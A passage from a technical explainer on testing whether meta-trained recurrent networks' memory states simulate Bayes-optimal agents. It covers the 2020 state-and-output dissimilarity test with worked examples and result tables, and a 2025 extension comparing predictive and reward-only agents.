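The certificates are proofs about the extracted machines, so applying them to the trained controllers requires a further assumption. For the first extraction method, the assumption is that no further run of the controller would change the extracted machine. With binary addition, the machine stopped changing after the fourth of 100 runs, which is encouraging but does not rule out a later change. For the second method, it is that the controller's state stays close enough to the extracted machine's state through runs of any length. Papazov and colleagues state both assumptions but do not prove them. They also prove that no general method can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, a maximum input length that would be enough to test.

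We can therefore prove an exact result about an extracted machine, without being sure how well that machine matches the network, or get an approximate result about the network itself. The proof covers every valid input to the extracted machine, while the 2020 regression test, which gives an approximate result, covers only the inputs in its sample.

Suppose that in the coin task a network's states after HT and TH are close together but not identical. Extraction with large boxes merges them and may produce the counting machine, while extraction with small boxes keeps them apart and may produce something closer to the history machine. How much surplus memory the network appears to have then depends on the size of the boxes. An approximate test has the advantage that it can measure how far apart the two states are.

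## The 2020 test: fitting a map between internal states

In 2019, Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict coin flips, plotted its memory states in two dimensions and compared the plot by eye with a diagram of the counting machine. The two looked very similar. A year later, Mikulik and colleagues made this kind of comparison quantitative. They fitted one function from a network's states to those of a Bayes-optimal agent and another in the opposite direction, then measured the errors in the states and outputs.

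### The two systems

The test uses tasks for which we can calculate the Bayes-optimal solution exactly. Mikulik and colleagues chose 14, all with episodes of 20 steps. In ten, the agent predicts the next observation from a source with a hidden parameter. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses at each step between two slot machines, called arms, and receives a reward.

In the prediction tasks, the Bayes-optimal agent's state is a short list of numbers, and the prior sets their initial values. The table shows how the agent updates them after an observation x.

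| Source | State | Update | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | α, β | add 1 to α for heads or to β for tails | probability of heads α/(α + β) |
| Three-sided die | α_1, α_2, α_3 | add 1 to the number for the side that came up | probability of side i: α_i/(α_1 + α_2 + α_3) |
| Normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance 1/τ | m, p | m becomes (pm + τx)/(p + τ), then p becomes p + τ | normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/p + 1/τ |
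| Exponential distribution with unknown rate | α, β | add 1 to α and x to β | Lomax distribution with parameters α and β |

For a coin whose bias is drawn from the uniform prior, α and β start at 1, so they are always one more than the numbers of heads and tails seen so far. This agent is therefore the counting machine with different names for its states.

In a bandit task with rewards of 0 or 1, the agent keeps one such pair for each arm. It looks up each pair's Gittins index, a precomputed measure of how much the arm is worth playing, and pulls the arm with the higher index.

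The other system is a network with an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer between two ordinary layers. An LSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps two numbers per unit, a cell state and a hidden state. The network's state consists of both numbers for every unit, so it has 64 numbers in the prediction tasks, which use 32 units, and 512 in the bandit tasks, which use 256. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task. Training took 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits, where the networks learned to maximise reward.

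### Giving both systems the same inputs

Comparing states makes sense only if both systems have read the same inputs. In a prediction task, the observations don't depend on what the agent predicts, so the same random seed produces the same sequence for both systems.

In a bandit task, an agent's choices affect what it observes, so two agents that play separately soon have different histories. Mikulik and colleagues therefore let the trained network play and fed the resulting actions and rewards to the Bayes-optimal agent, which updated its counts as if it had made those choices itself. They used the fully trained network's games even when they tested versions of the network from before or during training.

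These input sequences are called the reference inputs, and the results depend on which agent generates them. A good player soon stops pulling an arm that never gives a reward, so its games contain few histories in which it keeps pulling such an arm. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, let the Bayes-optimal agent play instead, which they consider more stringent, and published their code for the test. With either player, rare histories have little influence on the result. Mikulik and colleagues expected that the main difficulty with more complex agents would be generating inputs that cover enough of the possible experiences.

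### Fitting the map

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run both systems on the same 500 episodes and record their states at every step, which gives about 10,000 pairs of states.
2. Find the principal components of each system's states. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along them. Keep the first n, where n is the number of values in the optimal state (two to four in these tasks).
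3. Whiten the states by shifting and rescaling each component so that it has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Train a neural network φ to predict one system's whitened state from the other's. It has three hidden layers, each with 64 units for prediction tasks or 256 for bandit tasks, and training minimises the mean squared error.
5. Run both systems on 500 new episodes and measure the errors of φ there.
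6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the two systems swapped.

For step 4, Mikulik and colleagues used ReLU units and trained with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 200. The network φ has no memory. It receives a single state, without the inputs that led to it, so any information about the past must come from that state.

Step 2 loses nothing for the optimal agent, because n components are enough to describe its whole state. For the network, it reduces 64 or 512 numbers to between two and four. These components account for most of the variation in the trained networks' states, 94% for the coin with a uniform prior and between 88% and 97% across all tasks. But a direction in which the state barely varies may still have a large effect on the output.

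Whitening puts the errors on a common scale. Otherwise, doubling all of a network's state values would quadruple the squared error. After whitening, each dimension has a variance of about 1, so a map that always returns the average state has an error of about 1 per dimension. An error of 0.05 per dimension therefore means that the map fails to account for about 5% of the variance.

Whitening also gives every component the same weight. For the coin with a uniform prior, heads and tails are interchangeable, so the two components of the optimal state are the number of heads minus the number of tails, and the total number of flips. Over episodes of 20 flips, including the starting state, they account for 59% and 41% of the variance, but after whitening each counts for half of the score. The total rises by one at every step of every episode, so half of the score depends only on how well φ recovers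 the time step.

### State dissimilarity and output dissimilarity

Let N be the system whose states φ takes as input, and M the system whose states it predicts. In episode k at step t, N is in state s_{k,t} and M is in state m_{k,t}, both projected and whitened. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error over K episodes, T steps and n dimensions:

D_s = (1/(K·T·n)) Σ_k Σ_t ‖φ(s_{k,t}) − m_{k,t}‖²

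Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences in the n components.

Output dissimilarity compares what N does in its own state with what M would do in the mapped state. Write π_N(s) for the prediction that N makes from state s. For prediction tasks,

D_o = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t D_KL(π_N(s_{k,t}) ‖ π_M(φ(s_{k,t}))).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a coin, if N gives heads probability p and M gives it probability q, the divergence is

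p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if p = q. The formula for D_o adds up the steps of an episode instead of averaging them, so longer episodes tend to give larger values.

Suppose φ maps the network's states to the optimal agent's and D_s is zero. Then every mapped state is the optimal agent's actual state, and M's predictions are the optimal ones. D_o then measures only how far the network's predictions are from optimal, which we could have measured without looking inside the network.

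Comparing action probabilities would be misleading in a bandit task, because more than one policy can be optimal. If both arms look equally good, an agent may pull either. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compare rewards:

D_o = | (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t (r_{k,t} − r′_{k,t}) |,

where r is the reward for N's choice in its own state and r′ is the reward for M's choice in the mapped state. To reduce noise, they use the expected reward, calculated from the arms' true payouts, which the agents do not know. The absolute value is taken after averaging, so gains and losses can cancel. If the mapped state earned 0.5 more than the original in half of the episodes and 0.5 less in the other half, D_o would be zero.

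### Placing a mapped state in the network

To calculate D_o, we have to put M into the mapped state and read its output. This is easy if M is the optimal agent. For the coin, we reverse the whitening and rotation to get values for α and β, which need not be whole numbers, and put them into the prediction formula.

If M is the LSTM network, φ supplies only n numbers. In the coin task, that leaves 62 of the 64 undetermined. Mikulik and colleagues fill them in as follows:

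1. Find all 64 principal components of the network's states, so that the projection can be reversed.
2. Set the first two components to the values that φ gives.
3. Set each of the other 62 to its average over 500 episodes.
4. Reverse the projection to obtain 64 state values, put them into the network and calculate its output.

The implanted state therefore lacks any information the network stores in the other 62 components. If the network's output depends on that information, D_o can be large even when φ predicts the first two components perfectly.

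The test can also miss information that a network stores but doesn't use. For example, a network might store the counts of heads and tails in its first two components and a faint record of the order of the flips in a third component that doesn't affect its output. If it predicts perfectly, D_s and D_o can both be zero in both directions. Yet exact simulation fails from the counting machine to the network, because the network is in different states after HT and TH.

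### How the test relaxes the exact definition

Exact simulation requires that φ turn every trace of N into a trace of M. Suppose N passes through the states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T and M passes through m_0, m_1, ..., m_T on the same inputs x_1, ..., x_T. D_s is an average of squares, so it is zero only if every square is zero, which means that

φ(s_t) = m_t at every step, including the start.

M's trace is m_0 x_1 m_1 ... x_T m_T. Replacing each m_t with φ(s_t) gives φ(s_0) x_1 φ(s_1) ... x_T φ(s_T), so the mapped sequence is a trace of M. If D_s is zero on every possible input sequence, the transition condition holds exactly. When M is the LSTM network, this proves the condition only for the n components the test keeps.

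In prediction tasks, the output condition then follows if D_o is also zero on every input sequence, because π_N(s) = π_M(φ(s)) for every state s that N can reach. When N reads an input, its output is the prediction from its next state, and φ maps that state to the corresponding next state of M, so the outputs agree. The argument doesn't work for bandits, because different choices can earn the same reward.

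The actual test falls short of these ideal conditions in several ways:

| Exact simulation | The 2020 test |
|---|---|
| All input sequences | 500 sampled episodes of 20 steps |
| Mapped states equal M's states | Mean squared error, D_s, is small |
| Outputs are equal for every state and input | Average difference in predictions or reward, D_o, is small |
| φ may be any function | φ is a neural network of fixed size, fitted to data |
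| Complete states | First n principal components |

A low D_s shows that a map with a small average error exists for the sampled inputs, but because φ is fitted to data, a high D_s may mean only that training did not find a good map.

The test also never runs M from a mapped state. At each step it compares φ(s_t) with the state M has reached by reading the inputs itself, so D_s measures the total error after t steps, not the error a single step adds. To calculate D_o, we implant a state, read one output and discard the state, so the test doesn't show whether M would continue correctly from there.

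### One episode by hand

We can't calculate with 64 state values by hand, so consider an invented network with only two. One is the number of flips, n. The other, d, is the number of heads minus the number of tails, plus 1.5 if the last flip was heads or minus 1.5 if it was tails. Both start at zero. The network's state therefore stores the last flip, which the network doesn't need.

The network can still predict perfectly. Heads minus tails has the same parity as n. Since d − 1.5 and d + 1.5 differ by 3, only one of them has that parity, and it is the correct difference. We let the network's prediction vary linearly between the values of d that occur for a given n.

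The best map from the network to the counting machine recovers the counts with the same rule. It makes no errors, so D_s = 0. The network also predicts perfectly, so D_o = 0.

In the opposite direction, φ receives only the counts and must estimate d. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of d over all histories with those counts. For two heads and one tail, the histories HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely and give d = −0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so φ returns 1.5. Because n is the sum of the counts, φ computes it exactly. The table shows the episode HTH.

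| Flips so far | Counts | Actual d | Mapped d | Correct prediction | Network's prediction from mapped d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| HT | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

After HT, the mapped state is wrong but the prediction is right, because the network predicts 1/2 at both d = −1.5 and d = 1.5, and so also in between. After HTH, the prediction is wrong too. The network is at d = 0.5 after TTH, where it predicts 2/5, and at d = 2.5 after HTH or THH, where it predicts 3/5. The mapped state is halfway between these two values, so from there the network predicts 1/2 instead of 3/5.

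For this episode,

D_o = 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020,

using natural logarithms. The squared errors in d are 0, 0, 2.25 and 1, with an average of about 0.81. Over all episodes of three flips, d has a variance of about 6.85, so whitening turns this into 0.81/6.85 ≈ 0.12. The error in n is zero, and averaging the two dimensions gives D_s ≈ 0.06.

Averaged over all three-flip episodes, weighted by their probabilities, D_s is about 0.03 and D_o about 0.01. An exact check would reject this direction, but on the approximate test the same failure gives a D_s close to zero, where always guessing the average would give 1. In episodes of 20 flips, D_s would be even smaller, about 0.009, because the difference between heads and tails varies much more while the record of the last flip stays the same size.

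## What the 2020 test found

After training, the networks predicted and played almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents on all 14 tasks. A map from network states to optimal states worked well on nearly all the tasks. A map from optimal states to network states usually produced states close to the network's actual ones, but the network often gave wrong outputs from these mapped states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than the tasks require, which fits their results, though another explanation does too.

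### Behaviour before and after training

For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal predictions and the network's over the 20 steps of an episode. On the coin with a uniform prior, the median total over ten training runs was 3.178 before training and 0.006 after. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 would score about 2.7. The trained networks scored between 0.001 and 0.030 on the other coins, the dice and the normal distributions, and 0.066 and 0.005 on the two exponential tasks.

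For the bandits, the measure is the difference in reward between the network and the optimal agent. When both arms have uniform priors, training reduced it from 0.109 to 0.005. These must be averages per step, although the formula gives a total for the episode. A player who ignores the rewards collects 10 in 20 pulls on average, while one who stays with the first arm if its first pull pays, and otherwise switches for good, collects about 11.6. An untrained network should therefore trail the optimal agent by well over 1 in total. On the other three bandits, the trained networks came within 0.010 per step of the optimal reward.

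The ten runs for each task differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. The networks improved unevenly within the episode, learning different parts of the task at different times. They still matched the optimal agents in 30-step episodes, ten steps longer than those they had trained on.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained feedforward networks, which have no recurrent memory and saw only a window of recent observations. Short windows greatly reduced performance. When the window covered the whole episode, the feedforward networks nearly matched the recurrent ones on some tasks, such as the dice, but on others their performance levelled off below that of the recurrent networks.

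### From the network to the optimal agent

The table gives the median errors when φ maps the network's states to those of the optimal agent. The brackets show the prior from which each episode draws its hidden parameters.

| Task | D_s untrained | D_s trained | D_o untrained | D_o trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (Beta(1, 1)) | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.162 | 0.0006 |
| Coin (Beta(0.5, 0.5)) | 0.350 | 0.025 | 0.356 | 0.0008 |
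| Coin (Beta(1, 5)) | 0.445 | 0.023 | 0.419 | 0.0002 |
| Die (Dirichlet(1, 1, 1)) | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.194 | 0.001 |
| Die (Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)) | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.411 | 0.001 |
| Die (Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1)) | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.797 | 0.001 |
| Normal (Normal(0, 1)) | 0.356 | 0.116 | 0.375 | 0.010 |
| Normal (Normal(1, 1)) | 0.214 | 0.011 | 4.567 | 0.013 |
| Exponential (Gamma(1, 0.5)) | 0.415 | 0.193 | 120,000 | 0.842 |
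| Exponential (Gamma(5, 1)) | 0.185 | 0.028 | 13 million | 0.002 |
| Bandit, 0/1 rewards (Beta(1, 1) for both arms) | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Bandit, 0/1 rewards (Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2)) | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| Bandit, normal rewards (Normal(0, 1)) | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.419 | 0.011 |
| Bandit, normal rewards (Normal(0, 0.1)) | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.003 |

In the trained networks, both errors are small on almost every task. For the coin with a uniform prior, φ accounts for about 97% of the variance in the optimal state, and when the optimal agent is placed in the mapped state, its predictions match the network's almost exactly.

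The clear exception is the first exponential task. Its prior allows rates so close to zero that the observations have no finite average, so a few enormous values can dominate the optimal agent's running sum and make a mean squared error unreliable. Mikulik and colleagues also mention numerical problems in estimating the divergence for the exponential tasks, which may explain the huge values for untrained networks.

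The theory of exact simulation predicts success in this direction, because any system that behaves well has some map onto the minimal machine. The theory doesn't guarantee that a small network can learn such a map from two to four principal components. For the coins, D_s fell to about a tenth of its untrained value or less, so training made the counts easier to read from those components. But a network that also recorded the order of the flips could produce the same result.

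The projection already kept between 0.93 and 0.98 of the variance before training, and this share fell during training on 10 of the 14 tasks, so it is not evidence of learning either.

### From the optimal agent to the network

The second table gives the errors in the opposite direction, where φ maps the optimal agent's states to those of the network.

| Task | D_s untrained | D_s trained | D_o untrained | D_o trained |
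|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (Beta(1, 1)) | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| Coin (Beta(0.5, 0.5)) | 0.153 | 0.014 | 0.242 | 0.088 |
| Coin (Beta(1, 5)) | 0.326 | 0.010 | 0.289 | 0.156 |
| Die (Dirichlet(1, 1, 1)) | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.176 | 0.010 |
| Die (Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)) | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.325 | 0.024 |
| Die (Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1)) | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.024 |
| Normal (Normal(0, 1)) | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.461 | 0.111 |
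| Normal (Normal(1, 1)) | 0.015 | 0.006 | 1.277 | 0.746 |
| Exponential (Gamma(1, 0.5)) | 0.061 | 0.016 | 10.804 | 0.412 |
| Exponential (Gamma(5, 1)) | 0.217 | 0.021 | 12.984 | 0.601 |
| Bandit, 0/1 rewards (Beta(1, 1) for both arms) | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| Bandit, 0/1 rewards (Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2)) | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Bandit, normal rewards (Normal(0, 1)) | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.438 | 0.430 |
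| Bandit, normal rewards (Normal(0, 0.1)) | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.068 |

The D_o values for prediction tasks also appear to be per-step averages. An untrained network's predictions should depend little on its state, so D_o in this direction should be close to the behavioural difference. On the coin, die and normal tasks it is smaller by a factor of 19.8 to 21.4, which is about the number of steps in an episode.

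On this scale, the network trained on the uniform coin differs from the optimal agent by about 0.0003 per step when it runs normally, and by 0.030 when it predicts from an implanted state. The second figure is about a hundred times the first, but only a fifth of the untrained value. On the Beta(1, 5) task, where heads are rare, the trained value is more than half of the untrained one.

The results were worse on the bandit tasks. On three of the four, D_o was higher after training than before. With normal rewards and the Normal(0, 1) prior, the trained network's reward from implanted states differed from the optimal agent's by 0.430 per step. An untrained network playing on its own falls short of the optimal agent by about the same amount, 0.415.

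Mikulik and colleagues think the mapping most likely fails because the network has several states where the optimal agent has one. For instance, the network may be in different states after HTH and THH, while the optimal agent is in the same state after both. They don't find this surprising, because nothing in training rewards the network for forgetting the order of the flips. The networks also had room to store this extra information. Layers three units wide would in principle have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the tested networks had layers 32 units wide because the smallest networks trained more slowly and less reliably.

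This reading agrees with the exact theory, in which surplus memory breaks only the map from the minimal machine. Therefore, only the map from the optimal agent to the network can provide evidence beyond behaviour.

D_s is low in this direction, and on all ten prediction tasks it is even lower than in the direction that worked. This differs from the exact theory, where the mismatch appears in the states, so surplus memory should raise D_s.

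Two explanations fit this pattern:

- The surplus memory is real but takes up little of the variance. The invented network that stored the last flip alongside the counts would have a D_s of about 0.009 over 20 flips, which isn't far from the 0.015 of the trained coin networks. The extra information could also lie in the components that the projection discards, where D_s cannot detect it.
- The implanted states are faulty, because in the coin tasks the test fixes all but two components at their averages. Suppose a network had exactly one state for each pair of counts, but these states lay on a curved surface. It would have no surplus memory, yet the implanted states would lie on a flat plane instead of the surface, and the network could give wrong outputs there.

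To decide between them, one could compare the network's full states after histories with equal counts, such as HTH and THH. Mikulik and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so the high D_o is weaker evidence of surplus memory than it first appears. The low D_s is modest evidence in the network's favour because it shows that, on the prediction tasks, the main components of the network's state depend almost entirely on the statistics the optimal agent tracks. Good behaviour alone would not guarantee this.

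### Low state errors in untrained networks

The maps also worked surprisingly well on untrained networks. In the bandit tasks, D_s from the network to the optimal agent was between 0.028 and 0.119 before training, and training often made no significant difference. On the bandit whose arms had different priors, training raised D_s from 0.028 to 0.040. Untrained networks also had a D_s below 0.1 on all three dice.

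Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect. The name comes from reservoir computing, in which engineers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only an output layer. Each input changes the network's state, and the effects of earlier inputs fade gradually, so different histories tend to leave the network in different states. The state of an untrained network may therefore encode its whole input history, from which a regression can recover the counts.

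This hypothesis about these networks was not tested separately. It would explain why the effect is strong in the bandit networks, whose memory has 512 numbers instead of 64. However, φ receives only four components of that memory, so the hypothesis requires the projection to preserve the record of the counts.

D_o separates trained from untrained networks in this direction because it also depends on how the network uses its memory to choose actions. Suppose the first arm has given a reward on five of six pulls and the second on neither of two. φ may recover these counts almost perfectly from an untrained network's state, which gives a low D_s. The optimal agent then pulls the first arm when placed in the mapped state. The untrained network has no tendency to choose the better arm because its output weights are random, so the two agents earn different rewards.

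But D_o here is just an indirect measure of the difference in behaviour. In the untrained bandit networks, D_o was 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085, while the reward difference without any mapping was 0.109, 0.151, 0.415 and 0.083. After training, the two sets of values differ by no more than 0.003. So on the bandits, D_s hardly changes with training, and D_o reflects only the improvement in play.

### Do the networks "implement" Bayes-optimal agents?

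The title of the 2020 paper, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, is defensible if "implement" is used in a weak sense, which requires only that we can read each network state as a state of the optimal agent. The trained networks approximately meet this standard on nearly all the tasks, but the history machine would also meet it on the coin tasks.

A stronger kind of equivalence would require the networks to organise their memory as the optimal agent does. Mikulik and colleagues claim in their abstract that one agent can approximately simulate the other, and the results support this. In their conclusion, they also say that the experiments confirm a claim by Ortega and colleagues that fully trained agents and Bayes-optimal agents are "computationally equivalent". The results don't establish this, because Mikulik and colleagues define equivalence as simulation in both directions,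 and the outputs often failed to match in one direction.

Peer reviewers of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues noticed some of these problems. One thought the paper played down the failed direction, and suggested that the difference might reflect spurious patterns the networks had learned and might affect their behaviour on new kinds of task. The same reviewer saw little reason to expect anything other than optimal behaviour on such simple problems and wanted experiments that could rule out alternatives. Another was unsure whether the structural result was due to the networks or to the flexible map between them.

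A third reviewer objected to the claim that meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents. The reviewer pointed out that the value of a state in a two-armed bandit is a smooth, simple function, whereas in chess or Go choosing a move is hard even with a perfect summary of the past. In the published version, meta-learning "might serve as" such a technique.

Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose optimal solutions are known and easy to compute, which is rarely true of more complex tasks. The meta-reviewer doubted that such tasks have much in common with problems of real significance, but still recommended acceptance. The results also depend on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training reaching it. If either condition fails, the experiments don't show what kind of solution the network learns instead. The method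 itself doesn't require an optimal agent and could compare any two systems that can read the same inputs.

Their other main concern is how much of an agent's possible experience the sampled inputs cover. On the uniform coin, 500 episodes almost certainly visit all 231 states of the counting machine. But they contain at most 500 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 flips, about 0.05%. This matters because surplus memory consists of distinctions between such sequences.

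## The 2025 extension: which training makes learned states match optimal ones

Mikulik and colleagues suspected that their networks remembered too much because nothing in training rewarded them for forgetting. Kuo and colleagues therefore compared an agent that learns from reward alone with one whose memory learns by predicting what comes next, and ran the simulation test on both. The idea of training memory by prediction comes from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong.

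### Two agents that differ in what trains their memory

Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, which receives the current observation, the last reward and the agent's last action. A bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units compresses the recurrent layer's activity. A small policy network then chooses an action from the bottleneck's values alone.

In the reward-only agent, a standard design known as RL², reward trains every layer. In the predictive agent, training works as follows:

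1. The bottleneck's values at step t give the means and variances of a normal distribution q_t, and the program draws a short code m_t from it.
2. Two further networks, the decoders, receive m_t and the agent's action a_t, and predict the next observation o_{t+1} and the next reward r_{t+1}.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the decoders, the bottleneck and the recurrent layer to increase log p(o_{t+1} | m_t, a_t) + log p(r_{t+1} | m_t, a_t) − 0.01 · D_KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}).
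4. Reward trains only the policy.

The last term in step 3 penalizes changing the distribution from one step to the next, so a new observation should change the distribution only if doing so improves the predictions. The decoders and the extra training make the predictive agent 30 to 40% slower to train.

The 2020 test covered the recurrent layer. Kuo and colleagues also tested the bottleneck, because in the predictive agent that layer should hold a summary of the past. They gave the reward-only agent a bottleneck of the same size so that a narrow layer alone could not explain a better match.

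However, of the recurrent layer and the bottleneck, only the recurrent layer feeds back into itself, so the next state depends on it. A good match at the bottleneck shows that the agent computes something close to the optimal state and acts on it, but the recurrent layer may still store much more.

### Belief states and the Tiger task

In all the tasks, the agent cannot observe something that matters for its choices. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden possibility given everything it has observed.

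In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also pay 1 to listen, and then hears a sound from the left or the right, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.8. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, hearing a sound from the left changes it to

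b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

The belief b starts at 1/2, rises to 0.8 after one sound from the left, and reaches 16/17, or about 0.94, after two. Opening the right-hand door earns 10b − 100(1 − b) on average, which is positive only when b exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Opening therefore becomes profitable on average only after two matching sounds. In a harder version, the sound is right with probability 0.7, so two matching sounds raise the belief only to 0.84, and the agent needs a third matching sound to reach 0.93.

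The order of the sounds doesn't matter here, because left-right and right-left both return the belief to 1/2. An agent that is in different states after these two histories therefore has surplus memory. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so older sounds count for less. With an accuracy of 0.8, left-right now gives a belief of about 0.42 and right-left gives 0.58, so the agent needs different states for the two histories.

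### The other tasks

The remaining tasks also have solutions that Kuo and colleagues could compute:

- **Static bandit.** This is the 2020 task with uniform priors and rewards of 0 or 1, but with 40 steps instead of 20.
- **Dynamic bandits.** Each arm switches between a good and a bad condition during an episode of 300 steps, and the belief is one probability per arm. In the symmetric version, both arms pay with probability 0.9 or 0.1 and switch with probability 0.1. In a second version, one arm pays with probability 0.6 or 0.4. In a third, one arm switches with probability 0.5, which makes its past useless for predicting its future.
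- **Oracle bandit.** One of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 points to arm 3. Episodes last six steps.
- **Latent goal cart.** The agent sets the speed of a cart on a track. The goal is at +1 or −1, and the agent has to infer which from its position and a reward that is a noisy measure of its distance from the goal.

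In the oracle bandit, the best strategy starts by pulling the oracle, even though that pull looks like a poor choice. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the good arm five times earns 25.55 on average, ignoring the discount on later rewards. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the good one earns 14.4.

### Equal returns, unequal states

The ten settings are one static bandit, three dynamic bandits, four versions of Tiger, the oracle bandit and the cart. Both agents came close to the optimal return in eight of them. In the other two, the oracle bandit and the dynamic Tiger with an accuracy of 0.7, only the predictive agent did. On the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently.

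The table gives D_s, the mean squared error in the states, for maps from the optimal states to each agent's states. Only this direction of mapping can reveal surplus memory.

| Task | Bottleneck, reward-only | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, reward-only | Recurrent layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Dynamic bandit, symmetric | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
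| Dynamic bandit, unequal rewards | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.366 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.295 | 0.144 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

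At the bottleneck, the predictive agent has the lower error in every row, and Kuo and colleagues report the same for the dynamic bandit with unequal switching. The two agents often earned the same return with different internal states, so a test of behaviour would have missed the difference.

Errors are much larger in the predictive agent's recurrent layer than in its bottleneck. On the static bandit and both stationary Tiger tasks, that layer is also further from the optimal states than the reward-only agent's recurrent layer. Predictive training thus improved the summary that the policy receives, but did not consistently remove surplus memory from the state machine itself.

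In the opposite direction, from the agents' states to the optimal ones, the errors at the bottleneck were at most 0.054 in the eight settings that both agents mastered. The reward-only agent's error was slightly lower in six of them. This fits the exact theory, in which good behaviour already guarantees a map onto the minimal machine.

On the oracle bandit, this direction helps locate the reward-only agent's problem. The error was 0.005 from its recurrent layer but 0.065 from its bottleneck. The agent had mostly retained the oracle's answer in its recurrent layer but lost much of it on the way to the policy.

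### Why the errors differ from those of 2020

Kuo and colleagues call their recurrent-layer findings similar to those of 2020, but the errors appear in different places. In 2020, maps from optimal states to network states mostly had a low D_s and a high D_o, the error in the outputs. On the static bandit with uniform priors, D_s was 0.021 in 2020 and 0.114 for the reward-only agent in 2025. In 2025, D_o was low in both directions on the dynamic bandits and the Tiger tasks. For the reward-only agent's recurrent layer on the symmetric bandit, D_o was 0.022 in each direction.

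Differences in procedure explain at least part of this. For this bandit, Mikulik and colleagues compared only four whitened principal components of the network's state. Kuo and colleagues mention neither projection nor whitening in the appendix describing their procedure. Their map apparently has to predict all 256 recurrent units, so extra memory in any direction raises D_s.

The projection probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In the 2020 bandit, the discarded components held 4% of the variance, so including them would have raised the unexplained share from about 2% to at most about 6%. The recurrent units in the 2025 agents take values between −1 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 1, and an average error of 0.114 per unit means that at least 11% of the variance is unexplained. The 2025 agents also used a simpler type of recurrent unit, played episodes twice as long, and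 were tested on inputs generated by the optimal agent.

The projection may also explain the difference in D_o, because the 2020 test had to fill in the discarded components with averages. A map that predicts every unit avoids this problem. The low D_o in 2025 supports the suspicion that faulty implanted states caused some of the output errors in 2020. It also agrees better with the exact theory, in which surplus memory has to break only the transition condition. Running both procedures on the same network would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

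Leaving out whitening also makes D_s from the optimal states depend on the scale of an agent's state values. The two kinds of training may well produce bottlenecks with different ranges of values, so scale could explain some of the predictive agent's advantage in the table. Scale cannot explain its advantage in the opposite direction, where both agents' states map to the same optimal states and its error was also clearly lower on the static bandit (0.018 against 0.054), the oracle bandit (0.001 against 0.065) and the cart (0.002 against 0.024).

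### What produces the better match

The predictive agent differs from the reward-only agent in several ways, so Kuo and colleagues removed some of the differences separately. Removing the penalty on changes to the distribution made the match worse on most tasks. On the oracle bandit, the error from the bottleneck to the optimal states rose from 0.001 to 0.244. But on the static bandit, the error from the optimal states to the bottleneck rose only from 0.008 to 0.010, still far below the reward-only agent's 0.054, so prediction alone accounts for most of the improvement on that task.

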